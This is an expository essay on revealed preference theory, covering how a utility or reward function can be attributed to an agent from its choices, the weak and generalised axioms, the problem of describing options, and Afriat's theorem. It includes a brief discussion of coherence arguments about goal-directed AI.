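# Attributing a Goal or Scoring Function to an Agent from Its Choices

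## What it means to attribute a score to an agent

Attributing a score to an agent means assigning a number to each of its options so that the agent always chooses an available option with the highest number. The agent can be a shopper, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and it doesn't need to have stated a goal. Starting in the 1930s, economists developed the first tests of whether consumers' choices can be scored this way. Decision theorists and computer scientists have since asked the same question about choices among gambles, sequences of actions and artificial agents.

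A shopper visits a fruit stall on three days. On Monday the stall has apples and bananas, and she takes a banana. On Tuesday it has bananas and cherries, and she takes cherries. On Wednesday it has apples and cherries, and she takes cherries again. If she always prefers the fruit she takes to the fruit she leaves, then she ranks cherries above bananas and bananas above apples. The first two days' choices imply this ranking, and Wednesday's choice agrees with it. If we score cherries 3, bananas 2 and apples 1, she takes the fruit with the higher score each day.

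If she had taken an apple on Wednesday, no three numbers could have fit her choices, because the number for cherries would have to exceed the number for bananas, which would have to exceed the number for apples, which would have to exceed the number for cherries. Of the eight ways to choose over the three days, six fit a ranking and two are cycles like this one. Her choices could therefore have failed to fit a ranking, though a shopper who tossed a coin each day would fit one three times in four.

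### The terms

The agent is whatever makes the choices under study, in this case the shopper. Each fruit is an option, and the fruits on offer on one day form a menu. A choice function records which option or options the agent picks from each menu. In *Rationality*, Blume and Easley (2007) give the general form using a set A of alternatives, a family of non-empty subsets of A as the menus, and a function C that assigns to each menu B a non-empty set C(B) of picks. C(B) can hold several options because an agent that meets the same menu repeatedly may pick different options each time.

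A preference relation ranks the options, with a ≽ b meaning that a is at least as good as b in the agent's ranking. The relation is complete if at least one of a ≽ b and b ≽ a holds for every pair, and transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≽ c. The agent is indifferent between a and b if both a ≽ b and b ≽ a hold, and strictly prefers a to b if only a ≽ b holds. A score u assigns each option a number, and it represents the relation if u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≽ b. Economists call a score a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical feedback, a score that arrives step by step is usually called a reward.

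A preference relation or score rationalises the choices if every chosen option ranks at least as high as everything else on its menu. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. A score that gives every option 0 rationalises any choices, including the fruit cycle, because all the options tie. Blume and Easley exclude this flat score by requiring C(B) to contain all the best options on the menu, so that every option outside C(B) is strictly worse. An observer can also exclude it by fixing in advance a dominance order, a partial ranking that any acceptable score must respect. For consumers, the usual dominance order is that more of every good is better.

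### Why the numbers carry only order

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman imagines an agent called Jill who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Her preferences are complete, so every option has a row, and transitive, so no option needs more than one. Any numbers that increase from lower rows to higher ones can then serve as her score.

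So the scores 300, 2 and −50 represent her choices among the three fruits as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. For any strictly increasing function f, f(u(a)) ≥ f(u(b)) exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b). An agent that maximises f(u) therefore picks the same options from every menu as an agent that maximises u, and no record of such picks can distinguish the two. At this stage, it is meaningless to say that she likes cherries three times as much as apples, or that bananas fall halfway between. Economists call this kind of score ordinal. Hausman warns against saying that Jill takes the banana because it has more utility, as if utility were an ingredient of bananas. The number gives the banana's place in her ranking but doesn't explain why she ranks it there.

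Choices between gambles can reveal more about the shopper's preferences than their order, which is all that the three menus of plain fruit can reveal. Suppose she is indifferent between a banana for certain and a ticket that gives cherries with probability 0.8 and an apple with probability 0.2. Poole and Mackworth, in *Preferences and Utility*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, show that if her preferences over such tickets obey a few further axioms, an observer can use the probability as the score. Apples then score 0, cherries 1 and bananas 0.8, and each ticket scores the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores now reflect her preferences, and the observer is free to choose only the zero and the unit of the scale.

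Some rankings also cannot be represented by a score, although any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be. Hausman describes Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking violates the continuity condition in the standard theorem, and no assignment of real numbers reproduces it.

### From felt satisfaction to purchases

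Utility originally meant something people felt. For Jeremy Bentham, in 1789, it was a measure of pleasure and pain. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that by the mid-1930s economists insisted that people maximised satisfaction. When critics asked what satisfaction was, economists could only answer that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson said that, without its circular part, this claim meant only that people do what they do.

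In 1938 Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases. He wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase Blume and Easley quote. In this theory, the consumer has a limited income and faces given prices. Her menu is every bundle of goods she can afford, and she chooses the best one. The question is what her purchases must look like if that is true, and whether any purchases could show it to be false.

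Two purchases can be enough to show that no single score fits a shopper's choices, assuming she prefers more of both goods to less. In the first week, bread costs 1 and tea costs 2, and she spends 10 on two loaves and four packets of tea. Four loaves and two packets would have cost 8, leaving her money for more of both, so she must strictly prefer the bundle she bought. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 on four loaves and two packets, when her first bundle would have cost 8. By the same reasoning, she must now strictly prefer the second bundle to the first.

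Samuelson said that this comparison of two situations was adequate for two goods. He conjectured a condition on longer chains of purchases but could not prove that it was sufficient. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. Economists who test purchase data now generally use a related condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads back to its start and includes at least one strict preference.

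Samuelson's 1938 method requires evidence from choices, and an observer can adopt it without any view on what the consumer feels. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student and finds it misleading to read the proposal as a denial that anything goes on inside the consumer, because Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Hands likewise describes the usual history as three stages, with revealed preference last, and dates the claim that it is a separate stage to the 1950s.

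An economist studying a consumer can describe the options as goods, derive the menus from prices and income, and use the rule that more is better to determine which way the score must point. For a pigeon in a laboratory or a program that plays a game, the observer has to supply and defend the description of the options, the menus and the direction of the score. Such an agent may also be unable to report a utility, but this matters less than it seems because economists were already wary of such reports. Blume and Easley quote Fritz Machlup's 1946 remark that people's statements about their own motives are unreliable or at least incomplete. The choice function requires only a set of alternatives and some menus, so it can be used without goods or prices.

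### Acting as if, and having a score inside

The claim that an agent behaves as if it maximised a score is about its choices alone, whereas the claim that it contains a score and consults it is about the machinery that produces those choices. Physicists make the first kind of claim when they describe a ball rolling down an inclined plane as if it minimised a certain integral. They find the description useful, but, as Samuelson pointed out, nobody concludes that the ball deliberates.

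The first claim rests on a theorem that Hausman sets out. The theorem assumes the weak axiom of revealed preference: if the agent picks x from some menu that contains y, then it never picks y from a menu that contains x without also picking x. Write x R y if the agent picks x from at least one menu that contains y, and suppose that every pair and every triple of options occurs as a menu. R is complete because the agent must pick something from each pair. To show that R is transitive, suppose x R y and y R z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. By the axiom, if the agent picks z, it also picks y, and if it picks y, it also picks x. It must pick something, so it picks x in every case, which gives x R z. A similar step shows that the agent's picks from any menu are exactly the options in that menu that rank highest under R, so the agent acts as if it maximised R.

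The shopper example shows why the triples matter. If her choices from the three pairs of fruit form a cycle, they don't violate the weak axiom, because each pair comes up only once. But if all three fruits are on the stall together, whatever she takes will contradict one of her earlier choices.

An as-if description can yield predictions about an agent's choices. Samuelson considered a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. If it maximises profit, then under mild smoothness conditions all ninety-nine demand functions derive from a single revenue function, so they constrain one another. If a higher price for fertiliser makes the firm buy more caviar, a higher price for caviar must make it buy more fertiliser, and an economist can predict this without having observed it. Samuelson also named a case where the approach fails, the accelerator-multiplier model of the whole economy, which he could not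 usefully relate to any maximum.

But the as-if claim does not specify how the agent chooses. Two programs could make the same choices at the fruit stall on all three days. One stores a table with three entries that pair each menu with a fruit. The other stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for the three fruits and picks the fruit with the larger number. The as-if claim is true of both programs, but only the second contains a score. If the stall adds pears, the second program needs one more number, while the first needs a new entry for every menu that includes pears.

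Blume and Easley use this point to argue against the view that rationality is only consistency. On that view, the ranking just restates the agent's choices, and we can't infer from its consistency on old menus what it will choose from a new one. They observe that most economists in practice treat beliefs and desires as states that lead to action, because they want to explain how the motives of many people interact in a market.

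Hausman denies that choice can define preference. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although he could still elope with her. A ranking inferred from his choice would put death above eloping with Juliet, but he prefers eloping and falsely believes it is impossible. Hausman also argues that economists do not use a technical notion of preference defined by choice alone, even if they are free to define one. For example, explaining why private-prison shares jumped when Donald Trump was elected requires citing investors' beliefs as well as their wish for higher returns, which none of them had chosen from a menu. Hausman's objection seems right for any agent that can be mistaken about its options, because a score inferred from such an agent's choices mixes its goals with its beliefs about what is available.

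AI researchers face the same division. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes rational behaviour from rational reasoning and notes that behaviour is usually easier to assess because observers can see it. Someone observing a program may also be able to inspect its internal workings, which Samuelson could not do with consumers.

### Consistent choices and sensible goals

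Someone can pursue an absurd goal with perfect consistency. Hausman's example is Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. Ordinal utility theory gives no ground for criticizing that preference by itself. There is a conflict only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. More generally, Poole and Mackworth say that rationality places no conditions on what the utility function looks like. The goal need not be selfish either. Blume and Easley note that economists can model both altruism and racism as preferences that take other people into account.

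Consistency protects an agent against a particular kind of loss. A shopper with the cyclic ranking would pay a small fee to swap her apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for cherries, and a third to swap the cherries for an apple. She would end up with what she started with and less money. This money-pump argument supports the claim that preferences ought to be transitive, but Blume and Easley object to textbooks that use it as evidence that people's preferences are in fact transitive.

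Some philosophers find a purely formal standard of rationality too weak. Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. Hausman thinks this person seems irrational even if his preferences are consistent. Hausman may be right, but his judgement needs a premise about which ends are worth having, which a record of choices does not contain.

The opposite mistake is to infer a foolish goal from inconsistent choices. Blume and Easley describe a hungry but well-mannered dinner guest who always takes the second-largest piece. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, he takes the medium one. If the large piece is already gone, he takes the small one. His aim is ordinary, even though no score on pieces of food makes both choices strictly best.

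Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think something similar happens with large language models, programs that produce text. They say these models can look irrational in experiments because researchers evaluate them by measures that differ from the goals used in training. That may well be right, but researchers would still have to test separately whether the training goal is the score that fits a model's choices.

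### The order of work

The example of the polite guest shows that an observer must first decide what counts as an option. The guest is consistent again if the observer describes his choice as "the second-largest piece", but with fine enough descriptions everybody is consistent. Once the options are fixed, the observer can test whether any score fits the choices. Real choices often fail this test by a little, so the observer next measures how close they come to passing. Some failures may arise because the agent does not rank certain pairs of options at all, and for these the observer has to give up completeness, the assumption that the agent ranks every pair. There is a further problem if the agent chooses only actions, because the score of interest usually belongs to the outcomes of those actions. Many scores tend to fit equally well by this point, so the observer needs grounds other than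 fit to select among them. Finally, the observer checks whether the selected score predicts choices that were not used to find it. This last step leads to the question of goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts what the agent does.

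## Deciding what counts as an option

Redescribing the options was enough to make the polite dinner guest's choices consistent. Almost any record of choices can be made consistent this way, because the observer decides how to describe the options. She can learn little from testing for a score until she has settled on a description.

The simplest such test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. An agent that picks exactly one option from each menu violates it by picking x over y from one menu and y over x from another. One violation rules out every ranking in which the agent always picks the single best option, because the first pick would put x above y and the second would put y above x. Two menus can conflict this way only if they share at least two options, so the test's result depends on when the observer counts two options as the same.

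### Stew, salad and the last apple

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, describe a diner who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and the salad over the stew on hot days. An observer who ignores the weather records the same menu every day but different choices from it. Dasgupta and colleagues require a choice function to give one pick per menu, so under this description the diner has no choice function, let alone a ranking. If a choice function may give several picks, as Blume and Easley allow, the diner counts as indifferent between the dishes. This is hardly better, because indifference doesn't predict that his choice will change with the weather.

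Suppose the observer adds the weather to the description, so that there are four options: stew in the cold, salad in the cold, stew in the heat and salad in the heat. The menu contains the first two on a cold day and the last two on a hot day. Any ranking that puts stew above salad in the cold and salad above stew in the heat fits all his choices. Of the 24 ways to rank four options without ties, six meet both conditions.

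Their other example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, is a guest at a party. When the tray holds several apples, several oranges and several pears, he takes an apple. When it holds one apple and several oranges, he takes an orange. If the options are "take an apple", "take an orange" and "take a pear", he violates the weak axiom, because he chooses an apple over an orange from the first tray and an orange over an apple from the second. But taking the only apple would look rude, unlike taking one of several. If the observer treats these as different options, a ranking fits both choices: one of several apples first, an orange second and the only apple third, with pears anywhere below first place.

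Economists call the guest's pattern menu dependence, because his choice between an apple and an orange depends on what else is on the tray, whereas the diner's choice depends on something outside the menu. In both cases the finer description restores consistency, but it also weakens the test. Two menus must share at least two options for choices from them to violate the axiom. Under the finer description, the diner's menus share none and the guest's share only the orange, so no choices from these menus could have violated it. If the guest had instead taken an orange from the first tray and the only apple from the second, some ranking would have fitted those choices too.

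### Strategies are not outcomes

In a two-player game, a player chooses a strategy but cares about the outcome, which also depends on the other player's choice. Dasgupta and colleagues use a small game to show that a player who ranks outcomes consistently can look inconsistent to an observer who treats the strategies as the options. Player 1 picks a column and player 2 picks a row, neither seeing the other's pick. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

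| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player discards any strategy that never gives a higher payoff than some other strategy and sometimes gives a lower one, and both then repeat this with the remaining strategies. Player 1 discards c, because b always gives at least as high a payoff. Player 2 discards Top for a similar reason. Once c is gone, Middle gives player 2 nothing, whereas Bottom gives 1 against b, so player 2 chooses Bottom. Player 1 then chooses a and gets 2.

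Once b is removed from the game, Bottom no longer gives player 2 anything, and Middle gives 10 against c, so player 2 picks Middle. Player 1's best reply is c, which gives him 1. He has picked a over c when b was available and c over a when it was not, which violates the weak axiom. Yet he preferred a higher payoff to a lower one throughout. Removing b changed what player 2 would do, and so changed what player 1 could get from a and c.

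The violation also occurs in another game, which Dasgupta and colleagues solve by Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the players do not randomise, the game has a single equilibrium in which the first player plays a when his strategies are a, b and c, and a single equilibrium in which he plays b when they are a, b and d. Dasgupta and colleagues note that game theorists almost never require a player's choices of strategies to be consistent, and that this causes no concern because the player does not rank strategies.

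### Two hypotheses in one test

Their general argument starts from the steps of a test, in which an observer picks an agent, writes down its options and menus, watches some of its choices and looks for a violation. Writing down the options is the problem, because every option has endless features, such as the weather, the hour or the colour of the plate, and the agent ignores most of them. When the observer does not control the setting, the observer cannot tell from the choices which features the agent attends to.

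If she finds a violation, her description of the options may be right and the agent inconsistent. Or her description may be wrong, in which case the agent may be consistent or inconsistent under the right one. She cannot tell from the choices which is true, because she has tested two hypotheses jointly: that the agent's options are the ones she wrote down, and that it maximises some ranking of them. Nor can she try every possible description, because there are infinitely many.

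Passing the test is just as ambiguous. A second diner might pick on a whim and happen to take stew on the cold days and salad on the hot ones. The observer who records the weather would find him consistent, even though he never noticed the temperature. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that observed choices can neither refute nor confirm maximisation by itself.

This conclusion is logically correct but less damaging than it sounds. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that it is an instance of a general difficulty known as the Duhem-Quine thesis: nobody tests a hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses. An astronomer who sees a planet in the wrong place can blame the telescope. She can then examine the telescope, whereas an observer of choices can save the maximisation hypothesis just by adding a few words to the description of the options. A failed test is therefore informative to the extent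 that the observer has independent grounds for how she described the options.

### Boland, Caldwell and the replies to them

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland had already given another reason for thinking that nobody can refute maximisation, based on the logical form of the claim "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Nobody can verify this claim, because nobody can examine every decision-maker. Failing to find what someone maximises doesn't refute it either, since they might be maximising something that nobody has checked. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, traces the argument to the philosopher John Watkins, who had made it about statements such as "For every metal there is a melting point".

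Mongin replies with a counterexample. Consumer theory implies that, for every consumer, some continuous function V represents his preferences. There are infinitely many candidates for V, but a cycle of three comparisons, at least one of them strict, rules them all out, just as no numbers could fit the fruit cycle.

Mongin also discusses an example from Herbert Simon that helps to locate the mistake. The claim that there is a number k such that y = kx in every observation also asserts that something exists among infinitely many candidates, yet two observations can refute it. If y is 2 when x is 1, and y is 6 when x is 2, the first observation requires k = 2 and the second requires k = 3. Both observations are consistent with the claim that in every observation there is some k such that y = kx, because k can then differ between observations. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar point with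 the deliberately silly claim that everyone raised outside a clinic breathed, in their first year, some pollutant that makes all who breathe it at that age completely bald by twenty-five. Anyone raised outside a clinic who still has hair at thirty refutes it.

Boland answered that his concern was how economists use the hypothesis. When one function fails, its defender can always assert that some other function fits. But Mongin's cycle rules out this reply as long as the options stay fixed, because every function fails at once. The defender has to change the options, for instance by insisting that a bundle of goods on Monday is a different option from the same bundle on Friday. This is like allowing a new k for each observation. Mongin's own test assumes that the observer can tell when two bundles are the same, which Dasgupta and colleagues question. So Boland's conclusion can be defended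 by appeal to the description problem, though not by the logical form of the claim.

Bruce Caldwell accepted Boland's conclusion in 1983 but gave different reasons. He objected that the maximisation hypothesis does not specify what the agent maximises, so economists might as well say that it maximises "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the test needs only a ranking, whatever its basis. A cycle of strict preferences therefore rules out maximising either glitch or pleasure.

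Caldwell also said that an economist can attribute any violation to a change in the agent's tastes or information. In response, Dasgupta and colleagues define a maximiser as an agent with one ranking over all its options, so that a violation counts against maximisation whatever caused it, provided the options are described correctly. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, but it treats someone who permanently switches from coffee to tea in March the same as someone who wavers between them every morning. An observer may well want to distinguish the two. She can do so by treating "coffee before March" and "coffee after March" as different options, but this again lets her explain away a violation as a change in tastes.

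### A score for any behaviour at all

In the most extreme form of redescription, an observer includes the whole past in every option. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this against a common argument in his field that advanced AI will pursue goals because it will maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a score. Grace (2021) restates Shah's case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it, and notes that others had already observed that any behaviour fits some score.

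The construction starts from a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history the agent can reach. The score U(h, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy for T steps scores T, which is the maximum because each departure loses a point. If a departure could make the run longer, the observer can also set the score to 0 at every step after the first departure. Every policy therefore maximises the U constructed from it.

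Suppose a robot can only twitch left or right and runs for three steps. It can face one history before the first step, two before the second and four before the third, which makes seven histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Each policy has its own score, under which its action beats the alternative after every history. Learning that the robot maximises some score of this kind therefore rules out none of the 128. As with the diner, no two menus share an option, because "left after history h" appears only on the menu after h, so no twitch can contradict an earlier one. Requiring strict preferences excludes the score that ties everything, but not these scores. A score that depended only on end states would be much more constrained.

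If the options are whole histories, the shopper who pays to trade her apple round the cycle of fruit and back again may also have consistent preferences, because the observer cannot rule out that she wanted to make the trades. Grace compares this kind of case to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back. He finishes where he began with less money, but the airline has not exploited him, because he wanted the trip.

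Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some score, but argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences as well as its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument ends.

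She gives a similar example with a program called Assistant-Bot. It offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week without the morning classes that justified the higher price. An observer can invent a score that this sequence maximises. But if the program's internal motives are just gym access, better access and money, and it weighs them inconsistently between comparisons, then the program or its makers have a reason to change it. Grace guesses that such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed, though she says nobody knows how strong the pressure to make them is.

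If Grace is right, there can be a fact about which description of the options is correct, and that fact depends partly on the agent's internal workings. This fits with Dasgupta and colleagues, who call a description true if the agent itself would find it appropriate. But Grace admits that it is unclear what inside a creature should count as a preference, and that her argument may not apply to a creature that only has tendencies to behave in certain ways. Her argument also doesn't help an observer who has only the record of choices.

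### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to write down the relevant features before looking at the choices. An observer of diners might decide that the dish and the temperature matter and that the day of the week does not. If a diner then fails the test, she can't rescue the maximisation hypothesis by adding the day of the week. But her list may be wrong. If she leaves out the weather, a diner who chooses consistently can still fail. She will then know that her description of the options or the maximisation hypothesis is false, but not which one.

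The observer can also control the setting, for example by serving every meal at the same temperature. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that an observer could refute consistency if she controlled every conceivable feature and knew that she did, but they doubt that anyone could run such an experiment or even coherently conceive of it. Controlling some features still rules out the obvious excuses for an inconsistent choice, but her findings then apply only to the setting she created. A diner who always takes stew at 10 degrees may choose something else at 30. She also cannot hold everything constant, because the weak axiom compares choices from different menus. Someone defending consistency can always say that an apple next to pears is a different option from an apple without them.

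The philosopher John Broome proposed that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. If avoiding cowardice can justify a preference, then staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice's preferences are consistent. Otherwise, they form a cycle.

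Broome's rule lets taking the last apple count as a separate option because it is rude. It also seems to exclude the twitching robot's score, since it is hard to see why a particular past would make a left twitch better than a right one. But the observer has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and she can't tell that from a record of choices. If she thinks any preference can be rational, the rule excludes nothing. She may also misdescribe an agent whose reasons differ from hers. For example, a pigeon might treat grain from a red dish and grain from a blue dish as different things. If the observer sees no reason to distinguish them, she will count them as one option and may wrongly find the pigeon inconsistent.

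The remaining remedy is to require that a description predict choices from new menus. A description that includes the weather predicts stew on the next cold day, but one that includes the date predicts nothing about future dates. The description that separates the last apple from other apples makes a prediction that the observer can check. Because the party guest took an orange over the only apple, he should not take the only apple from a tray that also holds oranges and pears. The twitching robot's score fails the requirement because, after a history she has not seen, the observer cannot fill in the score until she knows what the robot does.

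This remedy needs more data, because the new menus have to share options with the old ones, and the finer the description, the fewer they share. It may also favour a description that is useful to the observer over the one the agent uses. If cold days are always dark, a description by daylight predicts the diner's choices as well as one by temperature, until there is a bright cold day. Even so, prediction gives the observer evidence against a distinction that makes no difference to the choices, whereas with the other remedies she can exclude it only by her own decision. She can combine prediction with the first remedy by announcing the features she thinks matter and then offering the guest trays he hasn't seen before.

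## Testing choices among goods with prices

Prices make it easier to identify a shopper's options, which are all the bundles she could have bought with the money she spent. If more of every good counts as better, an observer can use a set of receipts to test whether any scoring function fits the shopper's choices and, if one does, construct it. The observer still has to assume that the goods and the shopper's ranking stay the same across receipts.

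### What a receipt reveals

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and tea, and can buy fractions of a loaf or a packet. The bundle (a, b) is a loaves of bread and b packets of tea. In week one, bread and tea each cost 1, and she spends 6 on (3, 3). In week two, bread still costs 1 but tea costs 2, and she spends 6 on (4, 1). The observer works out what each bundle would have cost in each week.

| | Cost of (3, 3) | Cost of (4, 1) |
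|---|---|---|
| **Week one, prices (1, 1)** | 6 | 5 |
| **Week two, prices (1, 2)** | 9 | 6 |

When she bought (3, 3) in week one, she could have bought (4, 1) and had 1 left over for more of both goods, so she must strictly prefer (3, 3) to (4, 1). Her purchase in week two doesn't show which of the two she prefers, because (3, 3) would have cost more than she spent.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out the general rule. Let xᵗ be the bundle a shopper buys on occasion t, pᵗ the prices she faces, and pᵗ·x the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Then xᵗ is revealed preferred to x, written xᵗ R x, if pᵗ·x ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ. It is strictly revealed preferred, written xᵗ P x, if pᵗ·x < pᵗ·xᵗ. When the two bundles cost the same, the observer can infer only a weak preference, because the shopper may be indifferent between them.

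### Closing the chains

Some contradictions appear only when the observer links several purchases. Suppose the shopper at the fruit stall buys one kilo of fruit a day, at these prices per kilo:

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| **Tuesday** | 3 | 2 | 1 | bananas |
| **Wednesday** | 1 | 3 | 2 | cherries |

Each day, one of the two fruits she didn't buy was cheaper than the one she bought, and the other was more expensive. No two of her choices contradict each other. But together they reveal a strict preference for apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples, which no score can fit.

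GARP rules out any sequence x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ with xᴷ P x¹, whatever its length. A cycle made up only of ties is allowed, because the shopper may be indifferent among all the bundles in it. Afriat called his version of the condition cyclical consistency. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) states the condition as a requirement that whenever a chain of weak comparisons returns to its start, every comparison in the chain is a tie.

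To test GARP, the observer first fills in a table like the one for bread and tea and marks each R and P. She then closes the chains by taking each bundle xᵏ in turn as the middle one and marking xⁱ as preferred to xʲ whenever xⁱ R xᵏ and xᵏ R xʲ. Finally, she looks for a pair in which xⁱ is preferred to xʲ through some chain but xʲ P xⁱ. With 26 purchases, closing the chains takes 26³, or 17,576, steps. Checking every possible cycle separately would be infeasible because there are about 4 × 10²⁵ of them.

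With only two goods, the observer doesn't need to check the chains. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Hugh Rose that purchases of two goods satisfy GARP whenever no two purchases directly contradict each other. This is why the fruit example needed three fruits.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises a strictly increasing score must satisfy GARP, for the same reason that no numbers could fit the fruit cycle in the opening section. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse. If a finite set of purchases at positive prices satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing score fits all of them.

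The proof goes through a set of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when the observer can find a number uᵗ and a positive multiplier λᵗ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

Here uᵗ is the score of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is the extra score that one more unit of money would have brought her on that occasion. The term pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more xˢ would have cost than xᵗ. The inequality means that xˢ can outscore xᵗ by at most λᵗ times that extra cost. If xˢ was cheaper, the term is negative and xˢ must score less than xᵗ.

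Once the observer has these numbers, she can score any bundle at all, including bundles that the shopper never bought:

U(x) = min over t of { uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) }.

U fits the purchases because no bundle the shopper could have afforded scores higher than the one she bought. If she could have afforded a bundle y on occasion t, then pᵗ·(y − xᵗ) is at most zero, so the term for t is at most uᵗ. U(y) is the minimum of all the terms, so it is at most uᵗ too. The score of xᵗ is exactly uᵗ, because its term for t equals uᵗ and, by Afriat's inequalities, no other term is lower.

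For the bread and tea, Dziewulski and colleagues give a recipe that produces the numbers without trial and error. It starts with the bundles that have nothing revealed strictly above them, even through a chain. Here that is (3, 3), which gets u = 0 and λ = 1. The next bundle gets the highest u that the inequalities from the bundles above it allow, up to a ceiling of 0. For (4, 1), this is 0 + 1 × (5 − 6) = −1. Its multiplier must be large enough for the reverse inequality, 0 ≤ −1 + λ × (9 − 6), to hold. Any λ of at least 1/3 will do, and the recipe takes 1 because it never goes lower than that. Adding 1 to both scores changes nothing that matters and gives u = 1 for (3, 3) and u = 0 for (4, 1). The score is then

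U(a, b) = min(a + b − 5, a + 2b − 6).

In week one, she could afford any bundle with a + b ≤ 6, so no affordable bundle scored above 1. The bundle she bought, (3, 3), scores min(1, 3) = 1. In week two, she could afford any bundle with a + 2b ≤ 6, so no affordable bundle scored above 0. The bundle she bought, (4, 1), scores min(0, 0) = 0. Each bundle she bought therefore had the highest score of any bundle she could afford that week.

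In week one, the bundle (5, 1) would also have scored 1, so this score does not predict that she would choose (3, 3) over it. If the observer wants a score with a single best bundle on every budget, the purchases must pass a slightly stricter test, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which also forbids cycles of ties between different bundles. These two purchases pass that test too.

Other scores also fit her purchases. The numbers 3 and 0, again with both multipliers 1, satisfy the inequalities and give min(a + b − 3, a + 2b − 6). The two scores rank (4, 1) and (0, 4), which is four packets of tea and no bread, in opposite orders. Both give (4, 1) a score of 0, but the original gives (0, 4) a score of −1 and the new one gives it 1. Her purchases don't settle this comparison, because in week two, when she bought (4, 1) for 6, (0, 4) would have cost 8.

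Economists often assume that a shopper's score is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles always scores at least the corresponding weighted average of their scores. A shopper with such a score might prefer some bread and some tea to a lot of either. Afriat's theorem also shows that if any strictly increasing score fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one fits them too, so those purchases cannot show that she prefers a lot of one good to some of each.

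The theorem needs goods that can be bought in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who has 3 to spend and can buy only whole units. At prices (3, 2) she buys one unit of the first good, and at prices (2, 3) she buys one unit of the second. Each time she pays 3 when the other good would have cost 2, which violates GARP. But she may want as many units as possible and be indifferent between the goods. She can afford only one unit either way, and she has no use for the 1 she would save by buying the cheaper good. If she could spend it on something divisible, even something the observer never sees, buying the more expensive good would be a waste, and a maximiser would satisfy GARP again.

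### Grading a failure

If we halve the purchases of bread and tea that fitted no score in the opening section, she buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Each time, she spends 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4. Afriat's inequalities therefore require u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ². Since both multipliers are positive, each bundle would have to score less than the other, so no solution exists.

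GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who overpays by a penny once in two years fails just as one who buys at random does. Economists have therefore proposed several measures of how bad a failure is.

Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in 1973. The observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts xᵗ as revealed preferred to xˢ only if xˢ would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent on xᵗ. Lowering e discards comparisons between bundles of similar cost. The index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP or, if there is no highest value, the upper limit of the values that do. In this example, the comparisons remain as long as 4 ≤ 5e. They are ties at e = 0.8, which GARP allows, and strict at any higher e, so the index is 0.8. For a longer list of purchases, a computer finds the index by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it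 and running the GARP test each time.

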